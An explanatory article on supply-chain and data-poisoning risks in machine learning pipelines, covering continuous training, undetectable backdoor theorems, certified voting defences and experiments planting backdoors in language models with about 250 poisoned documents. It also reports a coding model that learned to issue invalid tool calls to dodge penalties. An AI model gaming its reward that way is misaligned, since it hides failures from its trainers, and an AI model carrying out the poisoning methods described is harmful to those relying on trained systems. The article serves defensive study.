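# Security risks of training data and model artefacts in machine learning pipelines

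## How machine learning changes the application security cycle

Application security means keeping attackers from misusing a program. Security teams look for flaws, have developers fix them, and make sure the program customers run is the one its developers meant to ship. Most of their methods deal with source code, because source code and the libraries it calls determine what an ordinary program does.

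Machine learning makes a program's behaviour depend on training data as well as code. Developers write code that reads a large collection of examples, the training data, and adjusts millions or billions of numbers, the weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. The training run saves the weights in a file, which the finished product loads. Two products with identical source code can behave quite differently if their makers trained them on different data. Anyone who can alter the training data or the weights file can therefore change the program's behaviour without changing its code.

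### The cycle for ordinary code

Suppose a developer fixes a bug in an online shop's payment page and commits the change, recording it in a shared repository that keeps every earlier version. A colleague reviews the changed lines. A static analysis tool checks the code, without running it, for patterns that often lead to flaws, such as a database query built from whatever a customer typed. A dependency scanner checks the versions of the shop's outside libraries against public lists of known vulnerabilities. A build server then packages the code and libraries, a test suite tests the package, and the company signs and releases it. Software monitors the shop in operation. When someone finds another flaw, a developer commits a patch and the cycle starts again.

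For a long time, companies left security to a check near the end of development. DevSecOps is the practice of building security checks into every stage of software development and operation. This change is commonly called "shift-left" because it moves checks towards the start of the timeline. *DevSecOps Practices*, a draft guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened for comment in September 2026, also uses the term.

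NIST divides the work into seven phases (plan, develop, build, test, release, deploy, operate) and sets control gates, which are conditions a change must meet before it can go further. Developers run analysers before they commit. The build system searches for leaked passwords and records how it made each package. Testers feed the package malformed input to see whether it breaks. Once the software is running, security staff check that production contains only authorised components. In this model, automated builds usually start when source code or configuration changes. The draft's new chapter on AI deals mainly with assistants that help people plan, write and check code.

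### The machine learning lifecycle

MLOps (machine learning operations) covers the practices and tools that automate collecting data and training, releasing and monitoring models. In August 2025, engineers from Dell and Ericsson tried to do for MLOps what DevSecOps had done for ordinary releases. Their guide, *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, came from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Evans and Shorov (2025), who helped write it, said in a launch post of the same name that they thought it was necessary because software developers now have to put datasets and models into their applications, data scientists have to write application code, and neither group knows enough to secure the whole.

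An invented example illustrates the stages. A company runs a messaging service and wants to stop fraudulent messages, such as fake parcel notices and fake bank warnings. It downloads a base model, which is a general language model that somebody else has trained and published. It then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, in this case messages labelled "fraud" or "not fraud". Users can report a fraudulent message that got through or release a legitimate one that the filter held back. Every Sunday night, an automated job adds the week's reports to the dataset, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model, tests the result and puts it into service.

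OpenSSF splits the lifecycle of such a system into nine stages:

1. Planning and design: the company decides what the filter must catch and what an attacker might try.
2. Data engineering: engineers collect, clean and prepare the messages.
3. Experimentation: data scientists try different algorithms and settings and compare the results.
4. Pipeline development and testing: engineers turn the experiment that worked into a repeatable sequence of steps that runs unattended.
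5. Continuous integration: a server merges and tests each update to the code and the model.
6. Continuous delivery or deployment: automated workflows package the model and move it into production.
7. Continuous training: new data arrives, and the pipeline retrains, checks and redeploys the model.
8. Model serving: the filter scores live messages.
9. Monitoring: the company tracks the filter's behaviour, and a drop in accuracy or a change in the incoming data prompts retraining or a return to an earlier version.

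A DevOps engineer would recognise most of this list. Continuous training is the real novelty.

### A new release without a commit

Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers last reviewed in August 2024, calls continuous training "a new property, unique to ML systems". The guide's most automated setup has two loops. The first starts when a programmer commits code. A server then builds and tests the parts of the training pipeline and deploys the pipeline. The second loop runs the pipeline, and it can start on a schedule or when new data arrives, the model's performance drops, or the statistics of the incoming data change. Each run produces a trained model that goes into service without anyone needing to open the source repository. In Google Cloud's tutorial *Build a pipeline for continuous model training*, inserting data into a database table is enough to start the training run.

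The difference is easy to write down. Let $C$ be the code, $B$ the base model and $D_t$ the training data up to week $t$. The weights in that week are

$$W_t = \mathrm{train}(C, B, D_t)$$

and what the filter does depends on $C$ and $W_t$ together. The ordinary security cycle checks changes in $C$. If nobody commits anything between week 11 and week 12, reviewers have no changed lines to read and the static analyser has nothing new to scan. But $D_{12}$ contains another week of reports, so $W_{12}$ differs from $W_{11}$, and a message that the filter stopped last week may get through this week.

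Google Cloud's guide to such pipelines recommends validating the data before training, so that missing fields or unexpected values halt the run. After training, the pipeline should compare the new model with the current one on a test dataset, check that its accuracy holds up across different segments of the data, and promote it only if it does better. These checks catch broken data feeds and botched training runs, but they are less suited to stopping an adversary. The guide also treats a significant change in the data's statistics as a reason to retrain, because models become outdated as the world changes. For the fraud filter, a sudden change could come from a new style of fraud or from a few hundred fraudsters pressing the "not fraud" button, and the rule leads to retraining in both cases.

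Slower attacks are even harder to notice. OpenSSF describes a hypothetical attack in which someone submits samples that look legitimate and pass the checks, so that the model drifts over several retraining cycles without setting off any alarm. This scenario follows fairly directly from how the retraining loop works.

How often teams deploy a new model varies widely. Teams at the lowest level of automation in the Google guide do so a couple of times a year, while Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can do so several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes Cursor's process. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with its coding model, Composer, turns the users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and deploys the new checkpoint (a saved copy of the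 weights). The process takes about five hours. The company has a commercial reason to do this, because in a live comparison with Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

One mishap in training Composer shows that a rule about which examples to keep can change a released product's behaviour, even without an attacker. The pipeline originally discarded any example in which Composer had issued an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Because a discarded example could never bring a penalty, Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A reviewer might have approved the original rule as routine housekeeping.

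### Code, training data and model artefacts

From a security point of view, a machine learning product has three components. A model artefact is any file that training produces and deployment uses. The main artefacts are the weights, and others include adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a base model), tokenizers (which split text into the pieces a model reads) and configuration files distributed with the model. The table uses the fraud filter as its example.

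| | Code | Training data | Model artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Source code, outside libraries, pipeline configuration | Messages, labels, user reports | Base model, fine-tuned weights, adapter, tokenizer |
| Who can write to it | Employees with commit rights; the maintainers of each library | Engineers, labellers, data suppliers, every user with a report button | The training job; the publisher of the base model; anyone with write access to the model store |
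| When it changes | When someone commits, or when a library publishes an update that the build accepts | Whenever a user reports a message | At every training run, or when the pipeline fetches a new base model |
| What an ordinary scanner detects | Risky code patterns, leaked passwords, library versions with known flaws | Missing fields and wrong formats at best | Known malware at best; the weights are only numbers |

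Coverage is incomplete even in the first column. OpenSSF points out that static scanners lack machine learning context. They may flag a dangerous function or a careless file permission, but not a weak evaluation script, and typical rule sets may miss an unsafe method of saving models to disk. A small configuration edit can also change the training data without altering any record. In one of OpenSSF's scenarios, an insider changes the mix of two data sources from 50/50 to 70/30 in favour of the less carefully curated one. Every record in both sources has already passed its checks, so validation may well miss the change, and the model gets worse.

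Far more people can add to training data than to any other part of the pipeline. A forged fraud report has the same format as an honest one and contains no executable code, so a malware scanner won't detect it. Nobody can read millions of records and predict what a model will learn from them. Fewer people can change model artefacts, but the usual tools are no better at inspecting them. OpenSSF concludes that two popular dependency scanners, Dependency-Check and Dependency-Track, fall short on model weights and on the origin of training data. Some model file formats can also contain code that runs as soon as a program loads the file.

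### Hashes, signatures and provenance

Application security has three standard ways to check that a file is the right one, and all three work on datasets and models as well as code.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one weight among billions gives a completely different result. Someone who knows the correct hash can therefore detect any change to the file. But an attacker who can replace a model on a website can usually also replace the hash printed beside it, so OpenSSF advises sending the hash by another route or encrypting it.

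A digital signature deals with that problem. The publisher uses a private key to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key approved this exact file. This helps only if the recipient checks the signature and knows whose to expect. Models often had no signature to check. Sarah Evans of Dell, who co-wrote the OpenSSF guide, said in OpenSSF's 2025 podcast episode *Securing AI* that a model downloaded from Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, came without the kind of signature that developers expect on code.

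Provenance is a record of where a component came from and what was done to it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for verifiable records of where, when and how a build system produced a file. It groups its requirements into levels, with stronger guarantees against tampering at higher levels. One purpose of the record is to let outsiders repeat the build. With ordinary code, a careful team can make a second build match the first exactly and confirm the match by comparing hashes. This is rarely possible with models, because a training pipeline is unlikely to produce the same weights twice. OpenSSF expects that teams will often have to test for "approximate" reproduction instead.

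None of these tools can verify that a model behaves well. If fraudsters have filled the week's reports with false labels, the Sunday job will still produce a file with a correct hash, the company will sign it in good faith, and the provenance record will be accurate. The record helps afterwards to identify which data went into the bad release.

### What attackers want

An attacker may want to change the model's behaviour, for example by making the fraud filter let one gang's messages through while otherwise working normally, or by making it so unreliable that the company switches it off. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated the second, cruder attack in 2008, when they showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless.

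Attackers may also aim to run code on the pipeline's machines. Those machines hold passwords, customers' messages and the means to publish the next release, so an attacker who controls them may not need to manipulate the model subtly.

An attacker's remaining aim is to learn secret data. Messages that users report contain names, account numbers and one-time codes, and a model's outputs can reveal parts of its training data. Even confirming that one person's message was in the dataset can breach that person's privacy.

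The standard taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) divides the field a little differently. It sorts attacks on predictive models by whether they disrupt the service, corrupt its outputs or compromise privacy, and leaves attacks on the hosting platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. A company that planned its defences from this document alone would overlook the takeover of its training servers. The taxonomy is more directly useful for describing an attacker's access. Apostol Vassilev of NIST lists four capabilities that an attacker might have: control over the training set, control over the model, control over the source code, and query access, which is the ability to send inputs and see the outputs. The first three cover the components in the table above.

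### Where an outsider can reach the fraud filter

The company's source repository may be well guarded, with review on every commit. An outsider still has several ways in.

- The report buttons give every account holder a way to write to the training data, and fraudsters can open accounts. Gmail has faced exactly this. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", and counted at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier between late November 2017 and early 2018. He gave no figure for how far any of them moved it.
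- The test set is exposed too if the company draws it from the same user reports. OpenSSF warns that poisoned test data can let a bad model pass, and here one campaign of false reports would corrupt both the lesson and the exam.
- The base model comes from a stranger. Its publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, could alter the weights, and a pipeline that always fetches the latest version would pick up the change by itself. Fine-tuning may not remove what they put there. Established companies build this way as well: according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Cursor started from the openly published weights of another model, Kimi 2.5, when it made Composer 2 and 2.5.
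- The software libraries that load and train the model have outside maintainers, as in any modern application. An attacker can also publish a malicious package under a name close to one of the company's internal packages and wait for the build server to fetch the wrong one.
- The live filter answers anyone who sends a message, since the sender can often find out whether it arrived. That is query access, and it allows both trial and error against the filter and attempts to extract what it learned from other people's reports.
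- The model store should be out of reach, but stolen credentials or a cooperative insider would open it. A file that someone swaps after the final test and before deployment goes live on Monday morning, unless the serving software checks its signature.

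## Why training data cannot be reviewed like source code

Besides the code $C$, the base model $B$ and the training data $D$, the fraud filter's weights depend on chance, because a training program uses random numbers to shuffle the examples and to set any new weights before the first step. The program usually generates these numbers from a single starting value, the seed $s$, so the full expression is

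$$W = \mathrm{train}(C, B, D, s)$$

An attacker who controls any of the four inputs can influence the model. Data poisoning works through $D$. Wang and Luan's survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classes it as an attack from data to model. Poisoning can also cause harm from model to data, by making it easier to find out whether a particular record was in the training set.

### A formal definition of poisoning

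Let the clean training set be $D = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)\}$, where each $x_i$ is a message and $y_i$ its correct label. The attacker chooses a trigger, a function $T$ that adds a pattern to a message, and a target output $y^*$. The attacker then changes a fraction $p$ of the records, called the poison rate, from $(x_i, y_i)$ to $(T(x_i), y^*)$. Training on the resulting set $D_p$ gives the weights $W_p$.

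Write $f_W(x)$ for the output of a model with weights $W$, and let $(x, y)$ be a new message from ordinary traffic with its correct label. The attack succeeds if, for some small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$,

$$\Pr[f_{W_p}(x) = y] \ \ge\ \Pr[f_W(x) = y] - \varepsilon$$

$$\Pr[f_{W_p}(T(x)) = y^*] \ \ge\ 1 - \delta$$

The first line means the poisoned filter is about as accurate on normal messages as a clean one, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the poisoning. The second means the filter gives the attacker's output on nearly every message that contains the trigger. The probability on the left of the second line is the attack success rate, which experimenters usually measure only on messages whose correct label isn't already $y^*$.

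These conditions describe a backdoor, and other kinds of poisoning need different ones. The attack on SpamBayes was meant to ruin accuracy, so it broke the first condition. Some attacks use no trigger. The attacker picks one message in advance and alters the training data so that the model misjudges that message without any change to it. An attacker who can only press a report button adds records instead of rewriting them, but the idea is the same.

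### Is data code?

Security engineers sometimes say that in machine learning "data is code". This is fair as a description of what data does. In a hand-written filter, a programmer might include a rule to block any message that links to a domain registered this week. If enough of the fraudulent examples used to train a learned filter contain such links, training produces weights that have much the same effect, without anyone writing the rule. A company therefore has good reason to restrict who can write to a dataset, to log changes and to keep old versions, as it does with source code.

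The programming language fixes what a line of code means, so a reviewer who reads a line that rejects every sender on a blocklist knows what it will do to any message. But the effect of a labelled message depends on the other records in the training data. Suppose a record contains an odd phrase and the label "not fraud". If a thousand other records contain the same phrase with the label "fraud", this one will probably make no difference. If only a handful of records contain the phrase, and all are labelled "not fraud", they may determine how the filter treats it. A reviewer who looks at the record alone can't tell which case it is.

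A diff, the list of changed lines that a code reviewer reads, doesn't help much either. It can list the 40,000 reports that arrived between week 11 and week 12, but it doesn't show what the filter will do differently. Comparing the two weights files is no better, because retraining changes a large share of the numbers even if the data stays the same and only the seed changes.

Testing a model on every possible trigger is impractical. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are $50{,}000^3$, or 125 trillion, possibilities. Trying them all at a million test messages a second would take about four years and would cover only triggers of that form. Nobody tests ordinary software on every input either, but its special cases appear in the code as branches with conditions, and tools can report which branches the tests have not yet reached. A neural network has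 no separate branch for the trigger that such tools could report.

Poisoned data is also harder to repair than flawed code. A developer who finds a flaw in code edits the line and rebuilds. Deleting a poisoned record from the dataset doesn't change the existing weights, so the company has to work out which records to delete and then retrain. If it can't identify them, it must go back to an older dataset and lose the legitimate reports that came in since. For the fraud filter, retraining takes one more run of the Sunday job. If the poisoned records were in the base model's training data, the company probably has neither the data nor the budget to repeat the training.

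### Proof is becoming practical for code

The gap between code and data is widening because formal verification, which is stronger than review, is becoming practical for code. It means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property on every permitted input, and it used to take experts years. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its language model Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

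*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that work on the proofs took a few weeks. It started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs to see whether it breaks. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes and show that the program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. They hold for 239 particular entry points and for a mathematical model of the machine, in which a single-threaded program runs on a RISC-V processor under Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

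Nobody has to trust Claude to write correct proofs, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model then has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). People do have to trust the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions is now the bottleneck.

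Formal verification requires a precise statement of what the software should do, which is much harder to write for a trained model than for ordinary code. "Does not crash" is easy to state, and it means the same for an image library as for a fraud filter. A company could prove that the software that loads and runs the filter does not crash, but the proof would hold even if the weights were poisoned. To prove that the weights are right, the company would need a formal definition of which messages are fraudulent. If it had one, it could program that definition directly and would hardly need machine learning.

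It might settle for a weaker property, such as that small changes to a message never reverse the verdict. Cryptographers have shown that even this can be infeasible to establish when the party that trained the model is dishonest.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key, and it sells a service that uses the key to change a few bits of any application, perhaps the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan.

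In the formal version, an honest training procedure returns a classifier $h$ whose output is $1$ or $-1$. A dishonest procedure returns a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and a key. For any input $x$, anyone with the key can compute a nearby input $x'$ such that $\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from $h$, where "efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. The two main theorems differ in what the bank may look at.

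If the bank can only send inputs and read outputs, the company can backdoor any classifier. The company adds a digital signature check that runs beside the original classifier and treats part of each application as a possible signature on the rest. When the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's verdict. An ordinary application will practically never contain a valid signature, and making one without the key would require forging a signature. Seeing many doctored applications doesn't help an outsider make a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography needs the same assumption. If the bank can open the file, however, it might notice the signature check, which the basic construction does not hide.

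The other theorem gives the bank everything: architecture, weights and training data. It covers a much narrower class of models, called random Fourier features, which compute

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

In this version, the training program draws the vectors $g_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ at random and learns only the output weights $w_i$. The dishonest company draws the random part from a different distribution, which looks right but contains a secret direction. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the verdict. To tell the two distributions apart, the bank would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that is hard enough for post-quantum cryptography to rely on. This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version, because anyone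 who sees an application before and after doctoring can subtract one from the other to get the key.

In this second construction, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, $s$ in the formula for $W$. A bank that audited the code and hashed the dataset would find nothing wrong.

The theorem also limits what anyone can certify from the weights alone. Suppose a training method, when run honestly, always produces robust models, meaning that no small change to an input reverses the model's classification. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, any efficient checker that approves the honest models will also approve the backdoored ones, even though a small change to any input can reverse their classification.

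A bank that hires a company to train a model could verify the training run instead of the finished model. The company would give a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed algorithm, using random numbers supplied by the bank or generated jointly. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The method also helps only if the bank already knows which algorithm it wants and is just renting computers, because a bank that is paying for expertise has no agreed algorithm to check against.

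Further training may not solve the problem either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network, by adding one layer, so that it computes the same function and ordinary gradient-based training never changes it. Rewriting a whole model this way would be conspicuous, because the customer's fine-tuning would have no effect. But most natural versions of the signature check survive such training even without being rewritten.

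The paper concludes that detecting backdoors in classifiers is "impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions. This applies to a detector that must work against every possible dishonest trainer, so some backdoors may still be easy to find. The strongest theorem covers shallow networks with a random first layer, and a second construction covers a related kind of network under a different assumption. In language models, by contrast, all layers are trained. The paper calls its construction a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a backdoor could be planted in a model's random starting weights and survive training.

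The attacker in these theorems is the trainer or someone with the same access. For the fraud filter, that means the publisher of the base model, not a fraudster with a report button, who controls neither the random numbers nor the finished file. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably not meet their definition, because statistical methods can detect the traces left by poisoned examples.

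### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If backdoors cannot be detected, a defender can try to process every suspect model in a way that removes any backdoor and does little harm to a clean model. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) offers this approach in reply to the impossibility result, and compares it to washing hands without first checking them for germs. Two of its four authors also worked on the earlier paper that presented the impossibility result.

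The method goes back to work on faulty programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Someone who wants $47 + 85$, which may be one of the bad inputs, can pick a random number, say 30, and use the program to compute $47 + 30 = 77$, then $85 - 30 = 55$, and then $77 + 55$, which gives 32, the right answer. Each of the three calls fails about 15% of the time, so the whole calculation fails at most about 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs were bad.

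The 2024 paper defines a machine learning backdoor broadly, as any malicious choice among the many models that meet the accuracy target. By this definition, a model that always passes the returns of a secret list of favoured taxpayers has a backdoor, even though no trigger is involved. A defence is secure if its output is essentially the same whichever of those models the attacker supplied.

Suppose the correct output is close to a linear function of $n$ input variables, and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. To get a safe output for a suspicious input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with $x^*$, chosen so that each on its own looks like an ordinary input. The defender runs the model on both points, extends the line through the two outputs to $x^*$, repeats this several times and takes the median. Most of the results are good even if the attacker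 has corrupted the model at $x^*$ and all around it, because the model must be accurate on most ordinary inputs to have passed its acceptance test. The number of model runs doesn't grow with $n$, whereas learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to $n$.

An older technique, randomized smoothing, averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of an input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already shown that it neutralises backdoors if the noise is much larger than the change the key makes. A dishonest trainer who knows the noise level can prepare for it, for instance by making the model give the wrong answer for every input close to a chosen one, including the noisy copies.

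The linear method loses precision because errors at the two distant points grow by a factor of about $n$, the number of variables, when the line reaches $x^*$. An improved version reduces the factor to about $n^{9/10}$ but needs an extra assumption about noise in the true labels. With 1,000 variables, and ignoring constants, the factor falls from 1,000 to about 500.

Similar results hold for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. For the yes-or-no functions, the method produces a complete clean model. The true function has a few large components, which any accurate model must share, even if it is backdoored. The defender finds these components using the suspect model, then measures their sizes again on fresh, trusted examples.

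All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the correct labels. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a modest random sample, but generally has to assume that the correct labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and that the attacker has no control over them. A label such as "this message is fraudulent" is unlikely to be close to a linear function of anything simple. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real models, which seems about right. It does show that a backdoor can sometimes be removed even when it cannot be detected.

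### Outvoting the poisoned records

Fraudsters who can only file reports are weaker than a dishonest trainer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a defence against them whose proof requires no assumption about what fraud looks like. The company divides the records into $k$ groups, trains a separate model on each group, and has the models vote on every message. A hash of each record determines its group, so inserting or deleting a record doesn't move any of the others. It therefore changes only one group and at most one vote.

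Take 1,000 models and a fake parcel notice. Suppose 620 models vote "fraud" and 380 vote "not fraud", a lead of 240. A vote that changes sides reduces the lead by two. If 119 votes change, the count is 501 to 499 and the message is still blocked. If 120 change, the count is 500 to 500, and the outcome depends on a tie-breaking rule fixed in advance. The guarantee for this message is thus 120 inserted or deleted records if ties count as "fraud", and 119 if they go to the runner-up. With $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the formula is

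$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise. An altered record counts twice, as one deletion and one insertion, so the same vote withstands 60 alterations, or 59 under the less favourable rule.

The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker words the records. It also applies when the training data may already be poisoned, which is useful because the company never has a dataset that it knows to be clean. The company can train on the data it has and count the votes. If it would take at least 120 poisoned records to overturn the lead, and the dataset contains fewer, a clean dataset would have given the same verdict. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers triggers, as long as the trigger can't fool models trained on clean data.

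The proof holds only if each model depends only on its own group. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the records before training and fix a random seed for each model. Otherwise, one inserted record might alter the training of other models by changing the order of the data or the random numbers. The fraud filter's 1,000 models would also all start from the same downloaded base model, so a backdoor in that file could sway every vote at once.

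The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model is trained on so little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on two standard image collections, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten categories). In the table, "records tolerated" is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a guaranteed correct answer. Total training time is the time per model multiplied by the number of models, on one graphics processor.

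| Data | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Records tolerated | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none | 5 hours |

The method does well on digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. On CIFAR-10, the best median guarantee is nine records out of 50,000, or 0.018%, and the accuracy of 70% is poor compared with the well over 90% that ordinary networks achieve. With 1,000 models, each is trained on about 50 photographs and classifies only 23% of images correctly on its own. The ensemble then classifies fewer than half of the test images correctly, so there is no median guarantee. Training can run in parallel, which makes the computation manageable, but the live filter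 would have to run 1,000 models on every message.

A variant does much better if the attacker can only change labels. Each model learns general features from all the images without their labels, then uses only the labels in its own group. With 1,000 models, the variant reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels. The fraud filter doesn't quite fit this case, because fraudsters write some of the messages as well as reporting them.

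*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each record in several models. But if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting schemes of this kind are already within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided that they use the learning method that needs the fewest examples. Any large improvement would then have to come from models that learn from less data.

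### How likely is an attack?

A company that ran the voting scheme would know, for each message, how many poisoned records the verdict could withstand. It would still have to compare that number with how many false reports fraudsters might file, which it can't get from a theorem. Gmail's experience with huge numbers of false "not spam" reports suggests that an organised group could easily file more than 120. Similarly, the cryptographic results show what a dishonest publisher of a base model could do, but not how many publishers are dishonest or would bother with anything so elaborate when a cruder backdoor might also go unnoticed. Theory gives limits and guarantees under stated assumptions, but estimating how likely an attack is requires evidence from incidents, and estimating how likely it is to succeed requires experiments.

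## Experiments that poison training data

An experimenter can plant a known number of poisoned records, train one model with them and one without, and compare the two, which a company with a suspicious dataset can't do. The most expensive experiments of this kind involve pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from text that developers mostly collected from the public web. The fraud filter's base model went through this stage long before the company downloaded it.

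Early experiments gave the attacker a fixed share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that controlling 0.1% of the training text was enough to make a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) repeat its confidential instructions word for word, or recommend one brand of printer over another. If attackers need a fixed share, large models have some protection, because developers train them on more text. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, which would take many web pages.

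### 250 documents in up to 260 billion tokens

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

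The experimenters tried to implant a crude backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document started with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. An attacker might use such a backdoor to make a model useless whenever it reads certain web pages, but the experimenters chose it mainly because they could measure it without further training.

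Their measure was perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. A model that picks every token from $k$ equally likely candidates has a perplexity of $k$, so gibberish scores high and fluent prose scores low. The experimenters had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the results. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had visibly broken down by then.

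The attack worked at all four sizes with 250 documents but failed at all four with 100. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.007% of the smallest dataset and 0.00016% of the largest, a share about 43 times smaller.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, though the curves aren't identical. According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, the smallest model was the slowest to learn the backdoor from 250 documents and ended with an increase of about 240, while the 7-billion and 13-billion models reached 400 to 500. With 500 documents, all four finished between roughly 355 and 460. If anything, the larger models needed fewer poisoned documents. The two largest began to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 125, and the smallest after about 150 to 250, whether its dataset was half, normal or double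 size.

### Other behaviours, other mixtures

Gibberish is easy to teach, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on poisoned text. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them.

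The distribution of the poisoned examples did matter a little. Training adjusts the model's weights once per batch of examples, and when batches contained a high proportion of poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. The experimenters suspect that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of successive adjustments, so concentrating the poisoned examples in fewer batches wastes some of them. An outsider's documents would be thinly scattered through the training data anyway.

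They also poisoned copies of Pythia saved at about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through its training. Each copy learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, regardless of how much clean text it had already seen. A batch contains 1,024 sequences, so this is roughly 4,000 poisoned examples, far more than 250. Some of the difference comes from packing the poisoned examples into so few batches, but the "near-constant" number of examples needed also depends on the behaviour and the set-up.

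### Count and share in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to test many combinations of clean and poisoned data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples were needed. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service. In that model, the German backdoor exceeded an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000.

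They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 runs. With $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, the attack success rate is about

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\beta, n) = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

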